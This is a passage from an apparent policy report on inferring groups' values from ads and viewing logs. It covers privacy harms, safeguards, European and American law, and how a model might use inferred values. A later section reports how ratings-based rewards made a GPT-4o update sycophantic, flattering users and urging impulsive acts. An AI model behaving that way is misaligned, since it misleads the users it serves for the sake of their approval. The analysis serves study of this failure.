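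The amount of detail matters too. A table by age and sex describes millions of people. A model that combines hundreds of ads or purchases can narrow the group to only a few people, so a statement about the group is almost a statement about each of them. An assessor should also consider whether the people described benefit, as women can when they use pay figures to negotiate. Voters gain nothing when a campaign learns which message alarms them.

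By these tests, ALPHA closely resembles ordinary social statistics when its team uses it to study how well audience data predict opinions and reports the errors. It resembles them less when a user asks it to speak for a group, and least when an advertiser uses it to write for a group, because then someone acts on the inference and the group has no way to know.

### Safeguards and what they leave open

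No single safeguard covers all three harms, and some reduce one harm by increasing another.

- Noise and minimum audience sizes. Meta could add noise to its figures and withhold them for small audiences. This would make it harder to learn about one person from the totals. It would not change what a model learns about large groups.
- Blocking particular inferences. Ioannidis, Montanari and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy Tradeoffs in Predictive Analytics*, designed a way for users to give ratings to a recommendation service so that it could not guess a chosen private trait better than chance. It worked for gender, age and political affiliation, and made predicted ratings less than 5% less accurate. Someone must choose the traits in advance, though, and the service may learn them from other data. The method also defeats the purpose of a project that wants to learn how groups differ.
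- Checking for stand-ins. A model may ignore a sensitive trait but rely on something that closely tracks it. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes checks for this in a model that chooses which women see ads for contraception, and in one that picks out students who need help. These checks apply to decisions within one system. They cannot stop someone else from using a released model differently.
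- Reporting the spread of opinion. A model can say that 70% of a group agree and 30% do not. This removes the error in the example of the 300,000, provided that the figures are right. A campaign can still use them to decide whom to target.
- Training on differences between groups. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Align*, describe three errors that models make about groups: exaggerating a difference, erasing it, or getting its direction wrong. They trained a model to match how survey answers change when one trait changes, such as education, while the others stay the same. In one survey, this cut the gap in accuracy between richer and poorer countries from 3.4 points to 1.1. The method needs survey answers from every group, and it still says nothing about which members disagree with the rest.
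- Learning from the individual. A model that relies on what a user tells it has less need to guess from her age or sex. But a long conversation may reveal her health, religion or politics, so a measure against stereotyping can increase the risk to her privacy.
- Changing how platforms show ads. Chen and colleagues suggest adding random variety to the ads people see, limiting what browser extensions can read, and capping how often vulnerable people see gambling ads. The platform would still have its own records and could still make the same inferences. To apply the cap, it would first have to work out who is vulnerable.
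- Restricting release and use. A developer can keep a model private, or forbid its use in political advertising, lending and hiring. This is the most direct protection against the third harm. It depends on the developer monitoring use and enforcing the rules, which becomes nearly impossible once anyone can download the model or the data.

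## Checking what European and American law permits

A developer can drop a voluntary safeguard at any time, but if it breaks the law it can lose the data or the model, or have to pay a large fine. As of December 2026, European and American law both protect identifiable people but do little to regulate published figures on groups. ALPHA's figures describe Americans, so European law matters mainly for a European version of the project or for a company with European users.

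The main European law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers organizations based in the EU and those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there. A reviewer should first check whether the data are personal, because the regulation applies only to personal data.

### Whether the data are personal

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, a regulator considers every means of identification that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The share of an ad's audience who were women aged 25 to 34 is normally not personal data, unless the audience was tiny. EU lawmakers evidently agree, since the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish a library of their ads with totals for the people reached, but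 forbids them to include personal data about those people.

A campaign ad may name a candidate or show a volunteer's face, and names and faces are personal data even when the ad is in a public library. A European lab that copied 1.5 million ads would need to remove the names and faces or have a legal basis for using them.

A company's logs of what each user watched or bought are personal data, and they remain so if the company replaces names with codes but keeps the key. In a 2025 case about comments that an EU banking agency had passed to a consultancy, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data might not count as personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. The GDPR therefore might not cover an outside lab's use of coded data, even when the same data remain personal for the company that sent them. Coded records can similarly fall outside the Common Rule.

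A trained model can contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, considered this in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Under the opinion, a developer that trained a model on personal data can call it anonymous only if the likelihood that anyone could extract that data from the model, or obtain it by asking the model questions, is insignificant. The opinion does not cover models trained without personal data, such as one trained only on group percentages.

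The GDPR can still apply when someone uses the finished model on a particular person. If a bank enters an applicant's name and age and asks the model how she probably votes, the answer is personal data about her, even if it is wrong.

### Consent, legitimate interest and the Cologne ruling

An organization needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data. For a company that wants to train a model on its users' logs, the realistic ones are consent and legitimate interest.

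Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it. A German court ruled in *LG Frankfurt (Oder): Meta Business Tools* that accepting a platform's terms is not enough. The case concerned the tools Meta uses to collect data from other companies' websites and apps. The court held that opening an account with such a dominant network does not show free consent. It held that the option of paying for an ad-free version does not show it either, because a person's freedom would then depend on her income.

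A company can process personal data without consent on the basis of legitimate interest if it meets three conditions. Its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest. The EDPB accepts that developing a chatbot can be such an interest.

A project that infers values could easily fail the second test. The EDPB considers personal data unnecessary if a model could achieve the same purpose without them. Published survey totals, like those Suh and colleagues used, don't identify anyone, so a company would have to show that its logs provide something the totals cannot.

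The third test depends largely on whether people could reasonably expect this use when the company collected their data. The EDPB considers that mentioning AI training in a privacy policy is not enough to show that they could. Regulators also consider how sensitive the data are, whether they concern children, and what safeguards the company offers, such as an unconditional opt-out before training begins.

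The Higher Regional Court in Cologne, Germany, applied the tests to Meta in May 2025. Meta had announced that it would train its AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and a consumer organization asked the court to stop it. The court refused after a preliminary review, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*. The decision is final, according to the German law firm Loschelder (2025), but it settles only the request for an urgent injunction.

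Meta said it needed users' posts to adapt its AI to regional customs, an aim close to pluralistic alignment. The consumer organization proposed that Meta instead use anonymized data, synthetic data, or only people's chats with its AI, but the judges did not find any of these a reliable enough substitute. In weighing users' rights, they relied on the facts that anyone could already read the posts, that Meta would remove some identifying details, and that users had about six weeks to object.

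The judges found that users could expect AI training only on posts made after June 26, 2024, the date Meta had first planned to start. They still allowed Meta to use older posts because other factors outweighed users' surprise. They did not weigh harm that the finished model might cause, which they thought people could challenge separately.

A streaming service could not rely on most of this reasoning. Its subscribers never published their viewing histories, so training on those histories would expose something new. Subscribers also cannot keep using the service without creating a log, whereas a Facebook user can make her posts private. An opt-out would help the company's case but would not make up for the fact that the data, unlike the posts in the Cologne case, was never public.

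### Whether the new purpose is compatible

The GDPR also has a general limit on secondary use. A company that collected data for one purpose may not process them for an incompatible one without consent or a law that allows it. To judge compatibility, the company must consider the link between the purposes, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for people, and safeguards such as replacing names with codes.

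Suppose a streaming service collected viewing histories to recommend films and now wants to use them to teach a chatbot what older Catholics believe. The two purposes are only weakly linked, subscribers did not expect the new use, and the histories may reveal their religion. Replacing subscribers' names with codes would help a little. Using the same histories to improve film recommendations would easily pass the legal test for reuse.

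The Cologne court held that the compatibility rule is not itself a permission to process data, so in its view a compatible use still needs a legal ground. The EDPB left compatibility out of its opinion on AI models, so a developer that satisfies the three tests for legitimate interest still has to pass the compatibility test.

### When an inferred trait counts as sensitive

The GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal, among other things, a person's political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has manifestly made public. The protected categories don't include a preference for fast trains, but a view on abortion or immigration is probably a political opinion, and some of the deeper values that researchers look for could count as philosophical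 beliefs.

The Court of Justice extended the prohibition to inferences in August 2022, in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded organization to declare his private interests, and an ethics commission published such declarations online, including the names of partners. A reader can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name, even though the name itself is not sensitive. The Court held that publishing information from which people can deduce a sensitive trait counts as processing sensitive data.

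In a 2023 case against Meta, the Court added that it makes no difference whether the revealed information is correct or whether the company was looking for it. Behavioral data often support only weak guesses, but a streaming service that labels a subscriber as conservative because she watches westerns cannot defend itself by arguing that the label is unreliable.

Under the same judgment, when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies. Read literally, this rule could let one subscriber's weekly church broadcasts block training on everyone's viewing logs. The Cologne court avoided this result for Meta by treating users' own public posts as information they had made public, and by holding that the prohibition protects other people mentioned in posts only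 once they ask Meta to remove their data. Other courts may not follow it, and the argument about public posts would not help with private logs.

All these rulings apply only when someone can make the deduction about a particular person. A table showing that 60% of women in a region probably oppose abortion does not let anyone deduce a named woman's view, so C-184/20 does not make it sensitive data.

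### The allowance for research and statistics

A company might avoid the compatibility problem by calling its project research or statistics. The GDPR presumes that both are compatible with the purpose for which the data was originally collected if the organization has safeguards, such as using no more data than it needs. Privately funded research can qualify.

For statistics, the regulation's introductory text also requires that the result be aggregate data and that nobody use it to support measures or decisions about a particular person. A streaming service that publishes how many viewers in each age group watched programs on climate change would meet both conditions. If it then used those statistics to train a chatbot to tailor its replies to each subscriber's age group, it would probably break the second condition, because the group's statistics would determine how it treated each subscriber.

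Sensitive data need a further basis in EU or national law. Germany, for example, allows research and statistics on such data without consent if the organization's interest substantially outweighs the person's. A university with a careful protocol might meet that standard, but a company training a commercial product would find it harder. Regulators have not settled how far training a general chatbot counts as research.

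### What has become of the proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to loosen several of these rules through the Digital Omnibus, its package for simplifying EU digital law. The Commission split the package into two tracks, as ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains. One track changes the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Parliament approved those changes in June 2026, and they have been in force since July. They include measures to simplify companies' compliance and a ban on apps that make fake nude images, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The proposed GDPR changes belong to the other track and are not law.

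The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data and to confirm that companies may train AI on personal data under legitimate interest. National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, rejected much of this at first. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a compromise text that dropped the new definitions of personal data and scientific research. In a second draft in April, the governments also opposed the article on AI training, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor had also seen no need for that article, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

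The governments had changed their minds about AI by October 21, when the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their common position. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds standards for coding records. The position would also let developers use some sensitive data to train models, subject to new safeguards.

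Observers disagree about how much the AI article would change. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describes it as allowing training when a company has a legitimate interest, while people keep their right to object. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb argues that regulators would have to presume the company's interest prevails, even for data collected decades ago from people who never dealt with the company. If noyb is right, the streaming service would no longer have to win the balancing test it would probably lose today.

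The governments cannot enact any of this without Parliament. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments tabled by members of Parliament. Rudl expected Parliament's position in February 2027, but its talks have paused because of a split in the largest political group, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation. A reviewer should apply the existing GDPR and check again for changes before a project starts.

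### What the AI Act requires developers to publish

The AI Act requires any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of the model's training content, using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for models released before August 2025.

In the template's section on user data, the company must answer yes or no to whether it trained on people's interactions with the model, such as their prompts, and whether it trained on data from their use of its other products. If it trained on data from other products, it must describe those products in general terms and list the kinds of content involved, such as text or video.

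A subscriber could therefore learn that a company trained a chatbot on data from its streaming service, but not how many people's records it used, on what legal ground, or whether it inferred anyone's religion from them, because the template does not require that information.

Many projects like ALPHA would not have to publish a summary. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training. Fine-tuning on ads uses a tiny fraction of that. The Act also exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research.

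### Why American law has no general purpose limit

The United States has no federal counterpart to the GDPR. Congress has instead passed separate privacy laws for particular kinds of data, such as medical records, credit reports and information from children under 13. Some of these laws limit how the data may be used. The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, for example, restricts disclosing what someone watched, so it would make it harder for the streaming service to give named viewing histories to an outside lab, but not to analyze them itself. Where no such law applies, a company may generally reuse data it obtained lawfully, unless it has promised not to.

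The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces those promises. It can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In February 2024, FTC staff warned companies that quietly rewriting their terms to allow AI training on data they already held could be unfair or deceptive.

The FTC applied this principle twenty years before the warning, in a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program. The company had promised not to share customers' information, but it rented the information to marketers and later changed its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC considered it unfair to apply the new policy to data the company had already collected. Gateway had to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and get customers' consent before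 sharing data collected under the old promise.

This protects people only against changes to what they were told. If the streaming service has told subscribers from the start that it may use their data to "develop new products", it can argue that training a chatbot breaks no promise. A European regulator would still ask whether subscribers could have expected their data to be used this way.

### Mobilewalla and the deletion of models

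The FTC came closest to regulating inferences in its case against Mobilewalla, a data broker in Georgia. When an app has space for an ad, it sends information about the user's phone, often including its location, to companies that may bid for the space. Mobilewalla kept this information even when it did not win the auction. According to the FTC's complaint, Mobilewalla used phones' movements to build audiences such as pregnant women and Hispanic churchgoers, and reported on the racial makeup of people at the protests after George Floyd's murder.

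The FTC announced a settlement with Mobilewalla in December 2024 and made it final the next month. The order bars the company from selling or using location data about sensitive places such as clinics and churches, with limited exceptions. It also sets a purpose limit, for this company only, by barring it from collecting auction data for any purpose except taking part in the auction.

The claim that matters most for inferred values, that sorting people by sensitive traits is itself unfair, was also the most disputed in the case. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the FTC's chairman in January 2025, opposed it, though he supported the claims about collecting and selling location data without proper consent. In his view, the law does not restrict the conclusions a company draws from data it acquired lawfully. Settlements bind only the companies that sign them, and no court tested either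 position in this case. A developer that obtains location data without proper consent can expect the FTC to object, but it can't assume the FTC would object to the inference alone.

The FTC has also ordered companies to delete models. Everalbum, a photo storage app, misled users about face recognition and used some of their photos to develop it. In 2021 the FTC made the company delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. A 2022 settlement required the weight-loss company WW to pay $1.5 million and delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

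These FTC orders keep a company from benefiting from data it handled improperly, whether or not anyone could extract a person's record from the model. European regulators can also order a company to delete a model. But the EDPB reasons that if a developer trained a model unlawfully and then made it truly anonymous, the violation should not affect the model's later operation. A model that retains only what groups supposedly value may well be anonymous, so after a violation it could be safer from European privacy law than from the FTC.

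### State laws on sensitive inferences

General privacy laws in about twenty states fill part of the federal gap. Most require a company to get consent before using personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it disclosed. Like the GDPR, California's regulations refer to what consumers reasonably expect.

California also counts inferences as personal information if a company draws them to build a profile of someone's preferences, beliefs or attitudes. Its attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers who request their data are entitled to see these inferences, even those the company made itself. Colorado's rules generally require a company to get consent to make "sensitive data inferences", which are guesses about traits such as religion, health and sexual orientation. There is a narrow exception for some inferences that the company deletes within 24 hours. Maryland forbids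 the sale of sensitive data altogether.

The GDPR lists political opinions as sensitive data, but California's and Colorado's privacy laws do not. A company could therefore need a Coloradan's consent to infer that she is Catholic, but not to infer that she votes Republican.

Two newer state laws concern AI training directly. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required companies covered by its privacy law to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models. A California law in effect since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information and, unusually, whether it contains aggregate consumer information. A developer that offered a model like ALPHA to Californians would have to disclose its use of aggregate information but would not need anyone's permission to use it.

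### Two projects compared

Suppose a lab trains a model on published audience percentages from an ad library, while a streaming service trains one on its own subscribers' viewing histories. Each wants its model to reflect what different age groups value and plans to offer it in Europe and the United States.

| Check | Lab with published group figures | Streaming service with its own logs |
|---|---|---|
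| Personal data under the GDPR | No for the figures, yes for people named or shown in the ads | Yes |
| Legal ground | Needed only for the people in the ads | Consent, or legitimate interest if group surveys would not do |
| Compatible purpose | Does not apply to the figures | Doubtful without consent |
| Sensitive inferences | Rules apply once someone uses the model on a person | Explicit consent likely where viewing suggests politics, religion or health |
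| Research or statistics | Not needed for the figures | Possible for group totals, unlikely for a chatbot that tailors its replies |
| AI Act summary | Only if the lab counts as the provider of a general-purpose model | The same, with the questions on user data answered yes |
| FTC | Little to enforce unless the lab deceives people | Stops broken promises and quiet changes of terms |
| US state laws | Mostly exempt, with disclosure in California | Consent for some inferences and new purposes |

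European and American law both permit the lab's work. Its main legal risk is breaching the library's terms, which only Meta is likely to enforce. In Europe, the streaming service will probably fail the requirement for a legal ground or the rules on sensitive data unless it obtains consent. In the United States, it can go ahead in many states if its privacy policy was broad from the start, but it will need consent from some subscribers in states such as Colorado.

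The service could avoid most of these obstacles by compiling statistics on what each age group watched and giving the lab only the totals. Compiling them would still have to comply with the GDPR, but it would do so much more easily than training on individual histories. The lab could then infer the groups' values and train the chatbot without holding any personal data. If the totals preserved the patterns, the chatbot might describe older Catholics exactly as it would have after training on the logs.

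### Why a group has few claims

A person could not object under the GDPR to that chatbot's description of her group, because the chatbot has no data about her. Nonprofit organizations can sue under the GDPR, as the consumer organization did in Cologne, but they enforce the rights of individuals whose data a company processes. American class actions likewise combine the claims of individuals. Neither legal system has a general protection for the interest that philosophers call group privacy.

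Other laws protect a group's members in specific situations. If an employer or lender uses the model's stereotypes to treat an applicant worse because of her sex or religion, she may have a discrimination claim. Defamation law offers less protection. In the United States, a false statement about a group generally gives a member a claim only if the group is so small, or the statement so specific, that people would take it to be about her. A false statement about all women over 65 in Ohio would not meet that test.

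American lawmakers would also find the gap hard to close. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted selling or using records of what doctors prescribed for marketing purposes. The majority treated creating and sharing information as speech under the First Amendment. A law against publishing conclusions about what a group believes would face the same objection, and it could also stop newspapers from reporting polls. Laws restricting particular uses of a model, such as screening loan applicants or presenting a stereotype as a real person's testimony, would be easier to defend.

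## Deciding what a model may do with the values inferred

A company can comply with every privacy law and still misuse what it has learned about a group. Suppose it has good evidence that most older women in Ohio regard climate change as a major threat. Its model could report that finding, speak as such a woman, assume that any older woman in Ohio who logs in shares the view, or take that position with every user. Each use has greater consequences than the one before and needs a stronger justification, although the evidence is the same.

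### Four uses of an inferred value

The examples below build on a survey question quoted in the ALPHA paper (Bhattacharyya et al.) about whether climate change is a major threat to the well-being of the United States. Suppose that 60% of Ohio women over 65 call it a major threat, 25% a minor threat and 15% no threat.

| Use | Example question | Answer a model might produce |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the group | What do Ohio women over 65 think about climate change? | "In a 2026 survey of 600 of them, 60% called it a major threat, 25% a minor threat and 15% no threat. The margin of error is about 4 points." |
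| Answering as a member | Answer as a 70-year-old woman in Ohio. Is climate change a major threat? | "Yes. The summers aren't what they were, and I worry about my grandchildren." |
| Adapting to a user | Should I put solar panels on my roof? (Her account suggests that she is 70 and lives in Ohio.) | "Yes. They may take 12 years to pay for themselves, but you'd be helping to fight climate change." |
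| Setting the default | Should our town close its coal plant? (Anyone may ask.) | "Yes. Climate change is a major threat, so the town should close it." |

A description has to be accurate and open to checking. The model should give the source, the date and the spread of opinion. If the figure comes from ads or clicks instead of a survey, the model should disclose this and report how well such inferences have matched people's own answers.

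A user who asks the model to answer as a member of a group knows she is getting an imitation. It can help her draft a questionnaire or rehearse a difficult conversation. But the imitation may mention grandchildren when no survey respondent did, or say yes when 40% of the group would not have. The company needs evidence that the model's answers vary as the group's do, and it should label those answers as simulated. The purpose matters too, since a town council should not consult the model instead of its residents. The ALPHA preprint promised an acceptable use policy that would have banned passing off a model's output as written by a person.

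The woman asking about solar panels did not ask for her group's opinion, and she may not know that the model used it. If she is among the 40%, the model has given her a reason she does not share. To justify adapting the model's answers to her, the company needs her agreement, a way for her to see and correct the assumption, and evidence that adapted answers serve the group's members, including those who disagree with the majority, better than ordinary answers do. Usually the model could instead ask her whether she cares more about cost or emissions.

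A more capable model may not solve this problem. In the two model families that Zhong and colleagues compared, the larger models matched group averages better when given a demographic profile, but only by applying stereotypes more precisely. A service that needs categories could group people by their judgments rather than by demographics. Sorensen (2025) found in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* that these groups predicted people's answers far better than the same number of demographic groups.

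The default needs the strongest justification because it affects people outside the group and people who reject the group's values. The company has to explain why the model should favor closing the plant, and showing how many people favor it is not enough.

### Three ways for a model to reflect differing values

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralism for language models.

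An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. If asked about the coal plant, the model would set out the cases for closing it now, phasing it out and keeping it open. A developer could find the range by surveying people, grouping similar answers and dropping those with too little support. The danger is false balance, in which a fringe view appears equal to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has.

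This form of pluralism does not require a separate model of each group. An earlier method combined models of different communities and used another model to summarize their views, but *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present the range of views directly.

A steerable model reflects a perspective that someone has chosen, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a single value. Somebody must decide which perspectives to allow, and one as broad as "older women" can hide differences among the people it is supposed to represent. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalization as steering. Steering therefore includes both answering as a member of a group, where the user picks the perspective, and adapting to a user, where the company picks it for her.

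A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a population does. This is useful to a researcher who wants to test a survey before sending it to people, but it suits a public chatbot less well. With the Ohio figures, 15 of every 100 users would be told that climate change is no threat, and none would hear the full range of views. Sorensen and colleagues warn that such a model would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and they ask which population a general product like ChatGPT should match.

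ALPHA's representativeness score measures distributional pluralism, with the US public as the population. Its steerability score combines steering with distributional pluralism. Neither score measures Overton pluralism, so a model could get 100 on both without ever telling a user that other people disagree.

Using inferred values to set a model's default answers needs the strongest justification. A high representativeness score would show that those answers resemble public opinion, but the developer would still have to argue that they should.

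### Whether behavior can show what a model ought to do

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, explain why that argument cannot come from the data alone. They consider the inference "Few people tell the truth. Therefore, not telling the truth is ethical." The premise may be true, but it gives no support to the conclusion. Philosophers call this mistake the naturalistic fallacy, or deriving an "ought" from an "is". The rule it breaks is

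(Nc ∧ Gc) → Np.

Nc means that the conclusion is normative (about what ought to be), Gc that the premises fully support it, and Np that at least one premise is normative. "Most people in this group favor the policy, so the model should favor it" breaks the rule. It needs a normative premise, such as "a model should favor what most people in the group favor".

A developer could add the general premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accept that this would make the argument valid, but they reject the premise. Most people cheat a little, so a machine that copied them would cheat too. People do not even want to hold all the values they see in others. In *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021), they add that the premise only moves the problem, because someone still has to justify making machines imitate us.

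A robotic wheelchair learned to move through crowds by watching pedestrians. It learned to keep right because the pedestrians it observed were considerate. On a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle people. Developers make a moral judgment when they choose whom such a machine should copy. Gabriel (2020) raises the same issue in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* when he asks whether large datasets should include the behavior of sociopaths. He concludes that AI cannot become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because people can be mistaken.

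Kim and colleagues still use observations of behavior to supply facts, while ethical principles supply the "ought." Suppose someone wants to steal a watch from a shop because he would like it and can get away with it. Applying one of their principles means checking whether he could still get away with it if everyone with the same reasons did the same. He could not, because shops would add security. Records of behavior could help show how shops respond to theft. Similarly, a developer who starts from the principle that a model should not mislead people could use behavioral data to learn which phrases mislead them.

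The argument applies most directly to the default. It does not affect an honest description of a group, which contains no claim about what anyone should do.

### Objections to preferences as the target

Some critics object even to making people's preferences a model's target. Gabriel distinguishes several possible targets, including a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her choices reveal, the preferences she would have under ideal conditions, her interests and her values. These can conflict. A smoker's purchases reveal a preference for cigarettes, but she may wish she could quit, and quitting would be good for her. A model trained on her purchases would learn only that she prefers cigarettes.

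In a 2024 paper that Li summarizes, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly to the assumption that preferences express values, since preferences can be superficial or fleeting. They also argue that individual preferences are a poor guide where people share norms. In a hospital, for instance, nurses may focus on holistic care and physicians on accurate diagnosis, but both work under principles such as respect for patients' autonomy. Averaging their preferences could miss both the difference and the shared principles. They propose instead giving an AI system norms suited to its role, worked out with the people it affects.

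*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises an objection like Sen's, that choices do not show people's motives, and extends it to disputes between groups. When two groups disagree about free speech, for example, a ranking of each group's preferences leaves out the reasons that might help them persuade each other or find a compromise.

Economists have tried to correct preference data by excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that the data cannot show which conditions should disqualify a choice, so excluding any requires a separate moral judgment. They propose models that represent values together with the reasons for them, but acknowledge that these are still mostly theoretical. The moral graph, which some of the same researchers built, is an early attempt.

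Preferences are still useful. If a user keeps choosing short answers, a model can give her short answers without knowing why she likes them. The reasons matter more when the choice concerns abortion, or when the model will apply one person's choice to someone else.

### The case for letting behavior count

Defenders of behavioral data can reply that every source of values starts from facts about people. A company's constitution records what its authors believed, and a survey records what respondents said. If clicks cannot establish what a model ought to do, constitutions and surveys cannot either. Consulting philosophers does not avoid the problem, since Kim and colleagues cite evidence that professional ethicists' intuitions are as vulnerable to bias as other people's. Someone must also choose the principles for Kim and colleagues' own system, and they do not try to defend their selection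 in detail. A developer who ignores the behavior of millions of people may therefore just be substituting the opinions of a few employees.

Training on curated data can also have effects that developers probably did not want. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested how 29 language models choose between job candidates. Models trained only on naturally occurring text showed small demographic effects. Models further trained on curated data showed much larger ones, favoring women and Black candidates and penalizing disabled candidates.

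The reply refutes the view that a survey or a constitution needs no further justification. But the sources provide different kinds of facts. A survey participant who says that a model should present both sides of a dispute has made a judgment about how AI should behave, while someone who scrolls past an ad has not. The participant can also explain her judgment, hear objections and change her mind.

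Developers still make choices when they infer values from behavior. ALPHA's team decided which platform to use, how to adjust the audience figures, what counted as interest and which tests to report. The public can read and challenge a sentence in a constitution more easily than a formula for ranking audiences.

Behavior is better used as evidence that a rule may be failing. If users in one region keep abandoning conversations about religion, the model's answers may be disrespectful of their beliefs, or they may be too slow. The developer can ask those users why they leave before changing anything. Gabriel argues that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept on reflection as fair, and people can only reflect on a principle if someone shows it to them.

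### How ratings helped make GPT-4o a flatterer

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened.

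During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how a new signal can change what a model learns. Suppose a user says she is quitting her job tonight to become a poet. A candid reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9.

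| Weights (main signal, ratings) | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

With the first weights, training favors candor. With the second, it favors flattery, although neither reply has changed.

OpenAI believed that the ratings and other changes, including improvements to the model's memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. This was an early assessment, so it does not establish how much of the problem the ratings caused.

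OpenAI's tests did not catch the model's sycophancy before launch. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it.

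OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. Two days later, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some updates early.

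OpenAI kept using ratings, which it still considered useful. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also acknowledged that one default could not suit 500 million weekly users, and it planned to let users choose between personalities and to look for democratic ways to gather views on the default.

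The ratings were much better evidence than ad delivery, since users had read the answers and chosen to judge them. Users still favored answers that pleased them in the moment over answers that served them well. A project that trains on weaker signals has more reason to test for such side effects.

Developers who align a model with a group's opinions should test for side effects in each group. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used three methods to align four models with the opinions of 13 demographic groups. The training also changed how sycophantic the models were, and the changes differed from group to group. They recommend reporting these changes alongside the gain in matching opinions. ALPHA's published benchmarks measure only how well the opinions match.

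### Prejudice, compulsion and preferences made by the platform

Some patterns in behavior reflect values that people reject. Kim and colleagues describe "ordinary prejudice", in which unconscious associations lead people to discriminate despite their own principles. Suppose landlords reply less often to applicants with foreign names, though most landlords sincerely oppose discrimination. A model trained on their replies could learn to rank those applicants lower. It may report the pattern to a researcher, but it should not apply it when a landlord asks for help choosing a tenant.

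People's approval of a value is not enough to make it acceptable. Kim and colleagues recall that a constitutional convention in Pennsylvania voted 77 to 45 in the 1830s to deny Black men the vote. The delegates had deliberated and knew what they were choosing. Similarly, if landlords openly endorsed their prejudice, rental applicants would still have a claim to fair treatment. A developer therefore has to consider the people a value would harm as well as the people who hold it.

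Compulsion mainly harms the person who acts on it. Suppose a man gambles online every night but has asked two betting sites to block him. His clicks suggest that he wants to gamble, but he made the requests to control that behavior, which suggests that he wants to stop. A model that adapts to him should therefore follow the requests.

A developer could abuse this reasoning by calling any habit it dislikes a compulsion. Someone who reads romance novels until 2 a.m. may be happy doing so. Unless the habit harms others, the developer should look for evidence that she wants to change, such as a block she has set or an answer she has given, and otherwise leave her alone.

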